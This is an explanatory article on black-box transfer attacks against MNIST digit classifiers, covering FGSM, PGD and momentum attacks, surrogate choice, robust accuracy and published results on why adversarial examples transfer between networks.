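# Black-box transfer attacks on MNIST: how the choice of surrogate model shapes measured robustness

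## What a transfer attack is and what it measures

A transfer attack is a way to make an image classifier, called the target, misclassify images without access to its inner workings. The attacker trains a separate network, called the surrogate, finds small changes to images that cause the surrogate to misclassify them, and submits the changed images to the target, which often misclassifies many of them too. Researchers run such attacks partly to imitate an intruder and partly to measure how robust a target is. The robustness score depends on both networks, so the same target can score differently when the surrogate changes.

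### The digits and the classifier

Much of the early work used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun had assembled by 1994 from scans held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the usual version as having 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 grayscale pixels. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9.

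In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST test digits to their writers and found that the first 5,001 images come from high school students and the other 4,999 from just 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits contribute little to the total error. They also give the usual margin of error for an error rate ν measured on n test images, which is about ±2√(ν(1−ν)/n). On 10,000 images, this is ±0.2 percentage points at a 1% error rate and roughly ±0.4 at 5%. Comparing two classifiers on the same digits is much more precise because both are tested on the same hard cases, so four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. Neither calculation accounts for the variation from retraining a network, which produces slightly different weights.

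A classifier h takes the 784 pixel values of an image x, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and returns ten scores, one per digit. Its prediction is the digit with the highest score, written argmax h(x). A loss function L(h(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the classifier gives the correct digit a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

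Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient has 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker raises the loss by brightening pixels whose gradient is positive and darkening those whose gradient is negative. If the loss rises enough, the model's prediction changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps.

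Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small, undefended convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. An FGSM attack using the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a model misclassify it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines adversarial examples by the attacker's intention, not by success. This suits transfer attacks, because an image that fools the surrogate may not fool the target. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and could not be used to measure robustness.

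The usual limit on MNIST is a budget ε on each pixel. In symbols, the changed image x′ must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the ℓ∞ norm on the left is simply the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may alter all 784 pixels at once, including the empty background, so long as none moves by more than ε and every value stays between 0 and 1. The standard budget on MNIST is ε = 0.3. A black pixel can then become a dark gray of 0.3 and a white one can drop to 0.7.

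That is a large, plainly visible change, but people can often still read the digit. The budget also stops an attacker from erasing a stroke or drawing a new one by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. Goodfellow looked for the closest pair of digits with different labels under the ℓ∞ measure, leaving out the 1s because many resemble 7s. The pair was a 4 and a 9, which differed by 0.76 at some pixel. Since 0.76 is more than twice 0.3, no single image lies within budget of both, and a classifier could in principle get every permitted version of each one right. At ε = 0.5, no classifier can be robust, because an attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray square.

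Researchers don't expect real attackers to respect the limit on how much an image can change. Goodfellow calls the restricted problem a toy game that is useful because it is clear and hard to win. The limit also lets researchers give each changed image its original label instead of relabeling thousands of attacked digits by hand.

### The procedure

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write a trained model as the output of a randomized procedure:

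h ← train(H, X, Y, r).

Here H is the architecture, X and Y are the training images and their labels, and r is the randomness of the run, which typically includes the starting weights and the order of the images. Primes mark everything on the attacker's side. A transfer attack on MNIST goes as follows.

1. The evaluator trains the target, h ← train(H, X, Y, r), and fixes its weights.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate, h′ ← train′(H′, X′, Y′, r′).
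3. For each test image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the attacker uses the weights and gradients of h′ to compute an image x′ᵢ within the budget ε that h′ gets wrong, or at least one on which its loss is high.
4. The evaluator feeds x′ᵢ, unchanged, to the target h.
5. The evaluator counts the target's mistakes.

With m test images, the error rate is

error(h, h′) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[argmax h(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The target's gradients appear nowhere in the calculation. Everything the attacker knows about how to fool h comes from h′, and the notation lists the ways in which h′ can differ from it. If only r′ differs from r, the surrogate is a retrained copy of the target. An attacker can also use other training images, a different architecture, or a training procedure with or without the target's defence.

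### What the attacker knows

Tramèr and colleagues define three attackers by what each is allowed to see. All three can use data like the target's, which for MNIST means more handwritten digits.

| The attacker has | White-box | Non-interactive black-box | Interactive black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure and architecture | yes | yes | yes |
| The target's own training images and labels | yes | no | no |
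| The randomness r | yes | no | no |
| The target's weights | yes | no | no |
| The target's answers to chosen inputs | yes | no | yes |

The non-interactive attacker mounts a pure transfer attack and never learns r or the weights. Both must be secret, because someone with the procedure, the architecture, the data and r could in principle rerun the training and reproduce the weights. The rule about training data is looser in practice. Tramèr and colleagues let their black-box attackers use the target's own training set, which makes them slightly stronger than the definition allows. It would be odd to withhold the training set when the dataset is public, as MNIST is.

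An attacker who can query the target can train the surrogate to mimic its answers. The transfer rate rises as the surrogate mimics the target more closely. If the target returns scores and not only a label, the attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. According to Goodfellow, an attacker who can't query the target relies somewhat on luck.

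Other sources define these categories differently. Under the definitions of NIST (2025), a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system beyond the ability to query it, and one who knows the architecture but not the parameters is a gray-box attacker. By these definitions, both black-box attackers in the table are gray-box attackers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, classifies them by whether the attacker may query the target, what the target returns, and the quality and the quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Two papers that both report "black-box accuracy" may therefore have tested quite different attackers.

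### Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy

The accuracy under attack is the share of attacked test images that the target still gets right:

A(h, h′) = 1 − error(h, h′).

The transfer score depends on the attack as well as on the surrogate and target networks. Papers differ on whether to include images that the target misclassified before the attack. On MNIST, where ordinary accuracy is about 99%, including them usually changes the score by less than a percentage point.

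Robust accuracy is the quantity most readers have in mind when they hear that a model is robust. It is the share of test images that no permitted change can make the target misclassify:

R(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ min 1[argmax h(x′) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all x′ such that ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

R depends only on the target, so no surrogate appears in this formula. An image counts only if the target classifies every point in its ε-neighborhood correctly. An attack tries only one or a few of those points, so R(h) ≤ A(h, h′) for every surrogate and attack method. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, states the general rule that attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, while certified methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists near a given image, give lower bounds that are often far below the true value.

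The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack is an example of how loose an upper bound can be. PGD using the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps from one random start, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Examples transferred from a separately trained copy never brought it below 95.7%. All three accuracies are valid upper bounds on R for the same network, but only the lowest gives us much information about R.

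*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines this gap using losses instead of accuracies. A model's obscurity to an attack is the worst loss possible within the budget minus the loss that the attack achieves. Unlike ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate of the real error rate, a robustness score systematically overstates the model's robustness. For transfer attacks, this bias may persist however long the attacker computes, because a perfect adversarial example for the surrogate h′ need not be one for the target h. The paper describes a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

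### Adversarial training

The most common defence in these experiments is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produced. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, the network would be robust to almost every permitted change, whatever algorithm found it. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so adversarial training uses FGSM or PGD to approximate it, and the defence inherits the weaknesses of the attack used. NIST counts adversarial training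 among three classes of defence that have held up against stronger attacks, though it makes training slower and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Why evaluators use transfer attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a target that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every transfer attack. The reverse does not hold, which raises the question of why researchers use the weaker test.

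One reason to attack a surrogate is that many attackers don't have the target model's weights. A company may keep its model on its own servers, or build it into a larger product where outsiders cannot query it directly. In one of NIST's examples, researchers got past the email protection of the security firm ProofPoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one. Mądry and colleagues set up the same situation on MNIST as a public contest, the *mnist challenge*. They published the training code and the architecture, kept the network's weights secret, and invited anyone to submit attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3.

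Publishing the code was deliberate and follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to defences. The defender should assume that the attacker knows the method, and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, like an encryption key. In a transfer attack, r and the weights serve as the key. Unlike a wrong encryption key, which decrypts nothing, a network trained with the wrong r may still serve the attacker quite well, and a transfer attack measures how well.

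The other reason is that the target's gradients can mislead a white-box attack. Some defences leave adversarial examples in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. The target then scores very well against the white-box attack even though it is still vulnerable. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it takes its gradients from another network, so Carlini and colleagues treat it as a check on the white-box result. If transferred images succeed where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was not working properly.

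A transfer attack remains a supplementary check. Leaderboard scores now come mostly from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks run directly against the target. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted for this purpose. Unlike AutoAttack, a transfer test also requires the evaluator to choose which surrogate to train. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a model that is as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data, and also trying a strong adversarially trained model.

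## How FGSM and PGD examples are made on the surrogate

FGSM and PGD are approximate ways to find the image within the budget ε on which the surrogate h′ has the highest loss. Both keep only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. FGSM computes the gradient once, while PGD recomputes it after every step.

### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the image near x. For a small change δ,

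L(h′(x + δ), y) ≈ L(h′(x), y) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient ∇ₓL(h′(x), y), and g · δ multiplies each pixel's gradient by its change and adds up the results. Each pixel contributes separately to this sum, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The adversarial image is

x′ = clip[x + ε sign(g)].

Here sign(g) is +1, −1 or 0 at each pixel, so before clipping, all pixels with a nonzero gradient move the same distance, regardless of the gradient's size. Clipping resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

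FGSM works because many small changes add up. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, FGSM raises its output by εmn. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, the increase is about 235m before clipping. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at random for each pixel changes the output far less, because the contributions cancel on average.

For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds exactly the permitted image with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images drawn from all ten digits. FGSM's linear model of the loss is only an approximation for a network like this, and the gradient after a step of 0.25 or 0.3 may differ considerably from the gradient at the start.

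### PGD

PGD corrects its course along the way. It starts from a random image within the budget and then repeats a small FGSM step:

x⁽⁰⁾ = clip[x + u], with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε,

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α sign(∇ₓL(h′(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y))].

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that keeps each pixel within its permitted range. For an MNIST pixel with original value v, that range runs from max(0, v − ε) to min(1, v + ε), and Π moves any value outside it to the nearer end.

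1. Add a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each pixel and clip the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project each pixel back into its permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01. An older version of PGD starts from the original image instead of a random point near it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls it the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM. Many of those papers set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so that no pixel can leave the budget. PGD can leave the budget because of its random start, so it needs the projection, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive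 Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Taking the sign amounts to dividing each pixel's gradient by its absolute value, so the steps don't shrink near a peak. Such methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. For instance, if the loss peaks when a pixel equals 0.105, steps of 0.01 may move the pixel from 0.10 to 0.11 and back for as long as the attack runs.

An attacker can also restart PGD from several random starting points. For individual test images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, although the local maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget. A white-box attacker can try all the resulting images on the target and keep any that succeeds. A transfer attacker who can't query the target has to choose by the surrogate's loss, which is nearly the same for all of them. *Investigating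 Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) notes that black-box evaluations allow only one attempt per image, which is why work on transfer usually drops the random start and uses I-FGSM.

### Five pixels by hand

The table below shows how both attacks change five invented pixels at ε = 0.3. The last column shows values for the case where no gradient changes sign during PGD's 40 steps of 0.01.

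| Original value | Gradient | After FGSM | Permitted range | PGD start | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 (−0.2 before clipping) | 0.3 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 (−0.3 before clipping) | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | +0.3 | 1 (1.3 before clipping) | 0.7 to 1 | 1 (1.2 before clipping) | 1 |

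Clipping cancels two of FGSM's five moves because a pixel can't go darker than black or brighter than white. Under the straight-line approximation, the loss would rise by 0.3 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 1.08 without clipping and by 0.84 with it. FGSM and PGD give the black and white pixels the same final values and differ only on the gray one, which started too far from its lower limit for PGD to reach that limit in 40 steps.

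### Cross-entropy and margin loss

Either attack can use any loss. Write z for the surrogate's ten scores and p for the probabilities it computes from them. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the true class. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced and which many papers call the CW loss, compares two scores:

M = (highest score of any wrong class) − z_y.

M is the wrong class's lead over the correct class on the surrogate, so it is negative while the surrogate is right and positive once it is wrong. The attacker maximizes min(M, κ), where κ is the target lead. At κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, so the attack stops there. At κ = 50, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 50.

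Zhang and colleagues give an example with three classes, scores of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, and the first class as the true one. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Cross-entropy pushes the scores in the proportions −0.36, +0.29 and +0.07, so it raises each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the surrogate gives that class. The margin loss pushes them by −1, +1 and 0, so it raises only the highest-scoring wrong class. Cross-entropy's push also shrinks as the true class's probability approaches 1, but this doesn't affect the sign step unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

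The choice of loss made little difference in a test that transferred I-FGSM examples between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Examples made on the surrogate ResNet-50 with the margin loss fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on 76.5% of images, compared with 75.4% for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy did slightly better against VGG-16, an older design, fooling it on 76.4% of images compared with 74.3% for the margin loss.

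An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong class by taking steps that lower the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability. The iterative version made the surrogate misclassify over 99% of images, but its examples transferred the least well of the three methods they compared.

### One defended target, three sources of gradients

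Mądry and colleagues ran these attacks on their PGD-trained MNIST network, computing them on the target itself, on an independently trained copy with the same architecture and defence, and on architecture B, a different convolutional network taken from Tramèr and colleagues. The target's accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, and the table gives its accuracy under each attack at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Target's own gradients | Separately trained copy | Architecture B |
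|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – | – |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – | – |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| Targeted PGD | 40 | 1 | 92.7% | – | – |
| PGD, margin loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |
| PGD, margin loss, κ = 50 | 40 (not stated for B) | 1 (not stated for B) | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

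Running PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts instead of 40 steps and one start takes 50 times as many gradient computations. This lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points in the white-box attack but only 0.3 points when the examples were made on the surrogate copy, so most of the attacker's progress on the surrogate did not carry over to the target.

Raising κ had the opposite pattern, gaining 0.1 points in the white-box attack and 0.6 points when the examples came from the copy. This makes sense if the two networks' boundaries lie in slightly different places. An image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's, and pushing it further makes it more likely to cross both.

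Whether FGSM or 40-step PGD was the stronger attack depended on the model used to make the examples. PGD was stronger by 2.4 points in the white-box attack and by 0.8 points from the copy. From architecture B, FGSM was stronger by 1.0 point, with target accuracy at 95.4% under FGSM and 96.4% under PGD. Both attacks used the same target and the same digits, and a gap of 100 images out of 10,000 is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. The result comes from a single trained version of B, so another training run might give a different gap. An evaluator who ran only PGD, the stronger white-box method, on B would have overestimated the target's robustness.

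### Why the stronger white-box attack can transfer worse

Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar reversal on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and transferred them among four versions of Inception, a family of convolutional networks. Two of the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Of the FGSM images that fooled one of these two, 56% also fooled the other, compared with 46% for I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the surrogate's particular weights, but said they had not studied this further.

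Part of that gap arises because the 56% and 46% exclude images that failed to fool the surrogate, and FGSM failed more often. When they counted every attacked image, the target's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. Counting every image also shrinks FGSM's average lead across all twelve pairs of different networks in their results from about 15 points to about 5. Mądry and colleagues counted every image on MNIST, so this exclusion can't explain the reversal there.

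Another possible explanation is that PGD changes pixels less than FGSM on average, and smaller changes may transfer less well. Forty PGD steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, so a mid-gray pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value can finish no more than 0.1 above it, although the budget allows 0.3. FGSM moves the same pixel by the full 0.3 in one step.

This limit should matter little on MNIST, because Goodfellow and colleagues describe its images as essentially binary, with each pixel roughly meaning ink or no ink. A fully black or white pixel has a permitted range only 0.3 wide, which 40 steps can cross. The limit affects mid-gray pixels more. If the gradient at such a pixel never changes sign, about a third of random starts are too far from the intended end of the range to reach it in 40 steps, and the average final change is 0.27 instead of 0.30.

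Changes of direction could reduce PGD's perturbation more. A black pixel starting from 0 needs a net 30 upward steps to reach 0.3, so at most five of its 40 steps can go back down once it has begun to rise. With 25 steps up and 15 back, it would end at about 0.1. These figures are calculated from the step sizes, not measured in the experiment.

The arithmetic also does not easily explain why PGD was weaker from B but stronger from the copy, since PGD took the same 40 steps on both. That explanation would require gradients on B to change sign more often. Overfitting explains the difference better. If PGD exploits fine details of the surrogate's loss, that should help when the target was trained in the same way and shares some of those details, but help little otherwise.

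Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, show a similar pattern. They attacked two PGD-trained targets from surrogates trained naturally, on FGSM examples, or on PGD examples. PGD was the stronger attack in all four comparisons with PGD-trained surrogates, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. FGSM was stronger in all eight comparisons with the other surrogates, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. PGD used the same number and size of steps throughout. The pattern didn't hold as clearly in their public MNIST contest, where FGSM and PGD examples from an adversarially trained copy were almost equally strong. FGSM also doesn't generally transfer better from naturally trained surrogates. Between two naturally trained copies of the smaller CIFAR10 network, FGSM left the target with 32.9% accuracy, while PGD left it with 6.6%.

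### Step count, step size and transfer

If long attacks overfit, adding steps should eventually make transfer worse. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) seemed to show this on ImageNet, where I-FGSM's success against other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. But the step size was α = ε/T, so each step also became smaller. With ten steps, a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient kept the same sign all ten times.

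Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps separately, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. Adding steps of a fixed size improved transfer until it leveled off. Larger steps also improved transfer when the number of steps was fixed, especially when that number was small. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. Transfer also rose with the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

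This is good evidence that the arithmetic matters on ImageNet, and that I-FGSM's poor reputation comes partly from stopping it too early. As they acknowledge, perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM could then never beat an attack that moves every pixel by the full budget. Their experiment doesn't settle the MNIST case, where PGD's steps already added up to a third more than the budget and the target had been trained against PGD. The most useful result missing from the MNIST table is 100-step PGD from architecture B. If it brought accuracy below FGSM's 95.4%, the reversal would seem to come from using too few steps.

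The best step size may also depend on whether the target is defended. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that large steps worked better against undefended ImageNet models and small steps against defended ones. The proposed reason is that a defended model's loss surface is less similar to the surrogate's, so only small steps find a suitable peak. On MNIST, this would favor PGD over FGSM against the defended target, but attacks from B showed the opposite. The two results are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet attacks also used momentum and transformed images.

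### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed the direction of each step instead. FGSM, in their account, underfits the surrogate because it relies on a straight-line approximation over too long a distance, while I-FGSM overfits by climbing into small peaks that other networks don't share. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total m of past gradients, starting from zero:

m⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ m⁽ᵗ⁾ + g⁽ᵗ⁾ / ‖g⁽ᵗ⁾‖₁,

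x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α sign(m⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾).

Here g⁽ᵗ⁾ is the gradient at the current image. Dividing it by ‖g⁽ᵗ⁾‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, prevents a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. At μ = 0 the method is ordinary I-FGSM. Transfer was best near μ = 1, which keeps all of the old total.

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, +2 and −1, in thousandths. I-FGSM moves the pixel's value up, down, up and down, returning it to where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the value up at every step. Momentum makes the direction steadier and the total change larger, and Dong and colleagues offer both as possible reasons for better transfer.

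All the attacks had a budget of 16 out of 255, and the iterative ones, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, ran for ten steps. On the surrogate, Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and both iterative attacks on 100%. Against Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. With Inception v4 as the surrogate and v3 as the target, I-FGSM did slightly better than FGSM, at 35.8% against 32.7%, and MI-FGSM reached 65.6%.

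In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the same order under a single protocol. They made examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on 12 other ImageNet targets, including five with defences. Average success across these targets was about 29% for FGSM, 22% for I-FGSM and 33% for MI-FGSM. Their I-FGSM took ten steps of 1.6 for a budget of 16, the kind of setting that Zhang and colleagues had found limits its transfer.

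Later methods did much better. Several average the gradients at points around the current image, or look for flat peaks, where the surrogate's loss stays high if the image changes a little more. An image on a flat peak should depend less on the exact position of the surrogate's boundary. Maximin Expected Flatness, the best gradient-based method in the benchmark, combines both ideas and averaged about 76% on the same 12 targets. Tao and colleagues instead replaced the sign with a scaling based on each pixel's past momentum, and also reported better transfer. They proved that their method converges on convex problems, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

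These gains were much smaller against the adversarially trained model, the benchmark's closest counterpart to Mądry and colleagues' MNIST target. Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 40.0% with FGSM, 39.7% with I-FGSM, 40.6% with MI-FGSM and 47.6% with Maximin Expected Flatness. These rates include any images that the model would have misclassified without an attack.

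## Why an example made on one network fools another

Two networks trained from different random starts have different weights, so it isn't obvious why an attack computed from one network's weights should work on the other. Transfer is even harder to understand if adversarial examples come from overfitting and extreme nonlinearity, as early explanations held, because separate networks should overfit in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues added that two models that misclassify the same adversarial example often assign it to the same wrong class, which overfitting doesn't explain either.

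### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative explanation starts from the straight-line approximation behind FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image x. A perturbation δ computed on the surrogate changes that loss by about g · δ. If this dot product is positive, the loss rises, and with a large enough ε the target misclassifies the image. Adversarial images should then fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues saw such a region when they moved a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction. The maxout network's ten scores changed almost linearly with ε, and its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

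The dot product may be positive for a separately trained target because, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so networks that resemble it would share its weak directions.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests transfer by making adversarial examples on a maxout network and giving them to two simpler models. One is softmax regression, a linear classifier with ten outputs. The other is a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear and is confident only near particular points in image space. On images that the maxout network got wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that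 gap exists because the two models make mistakes at different rates. Counting only the images that each model also got wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's digit 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time.

The 84.6% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated classifiers would both tend to confuse similar digits, such as reading a damaged 4 as a 9. The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same maxout examples, but each percentage covers only the images that its own model got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behavior is a major cause of transfer, but not the only one.

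*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) supports the linear part of this account. It studies PGD attacks confined to a random subspace V of the full image space X. For a linear two-class model, success depends on the budget ε and the number of dimensions only through the quantity ε(dim V / dim X)^(1/q). Under the ℓ∞ limit, q = 1, so an attacker restricted to half the dimensions needs twice the budget. Neural image classifiers followed the same rule closely. This suggests that networks behave almost linearly near an image, but it doesn't show that two networks share adversarial directions.

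### A worked example

Suppose a linear target has 784 weights, each either +0.05 or −0.05, and its score for the correct class leads by 2. A white-box FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 moves every pixel against its weight and lowers the lead by

784 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 11.76,

which is almost six times what it needs.

A transfer attacker uses the signs of the surrogate's weights instead of the target's. If the two agree on a share p of the pixels, those pixels lower the lead by 11.76p and the others raise it by 11.76(1 − p), for a net reduction of 11.76(2p − 1).

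| Share of signs that agree, p | Angle between the perturbation and the best direction | Reduction in the lead | Target fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 11.76 | yes |
| 0.60 | 78° | 2.35 | yes |
| 0.55 | 84° | 1.18 | no |
| 0.50 | 90° | 0 | no |

The attack still works when the surrogate gives the wrong sign for four pixels in ten. To break even, the surrogate's signs must match the target's on a fraction p = 0.585 of the pixels, or about 459 of 784. Randomly chosen signs would almost never match on that many, because they would usually match on between 364 and 420.

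These figures leave out clipping. If clipping canceled half of the moves evenly, the white-box reduction would be 5.88 and the surrogate would need to match about 67% of the signs. Real weights also differ in size, so matching the signs matters more for pixels with large weights.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this reasoning into a general formula. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, its ordinary straight-line length, to ε. Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the target's. The attacker's best step under the straight-line approximation is εĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, which raises the target's loss by about

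Δ = ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε × S × R,

where S = ‖g‖₂ and R = (ĝ · g)/(‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂).

S is the size of the target's gradient and doesn't depend on the surrogate. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it equals 1 in a white-box attack. Under the ℓ∞ limit, S becomes the sum of the absolute values in g. In the worked example, that sum is 39.2 and 2p − 1 replaces R.

Their third quantity, V, measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies when the attacker retrains it on fresh samples of data:

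V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²,

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E averages over training sets. If V is large, the peak that the attack climbs may exist only on that one surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested all three on MNIST 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. They used five kinds of differentiable model, including linear classifiers and a small fully connected network. Each kind had a more complex version and a simple, strongly regularized one, meaning that a strong penalty during training kept the learned function smooth. They also used random forests, which combine many decision trees, as targets.

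The simpler version was the better surrogate for all five kinds of model, with p-values below 0.01. With ten repetitions, the test gives a p-value that low only if the same version does better every time. Simpler surrogates also had lower V. As targets, the simpler versions had smaller gradients and were harder to attack than the complex versions of the same model. Gradient size, S, predicted vulnerability less well across different kinds of model, since the logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable target.

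Gradient alignment (R) predicted transfer well. When two models' gradients aligned more closely, the perturbations computed on them were more similar, and the transfer attack's error rate was closer to the white-box attack's. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the attacker's images caused error rates similar to those from surrogates trained on all of them, at least when the surrogates were simple.

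Random forests have no gradient, yet small perturbations made on most of the surrogates fooled them. A rule in one tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's prediction. The formula can't describe this target because a tree's output jumps at a threshold instead of changing smoothly.

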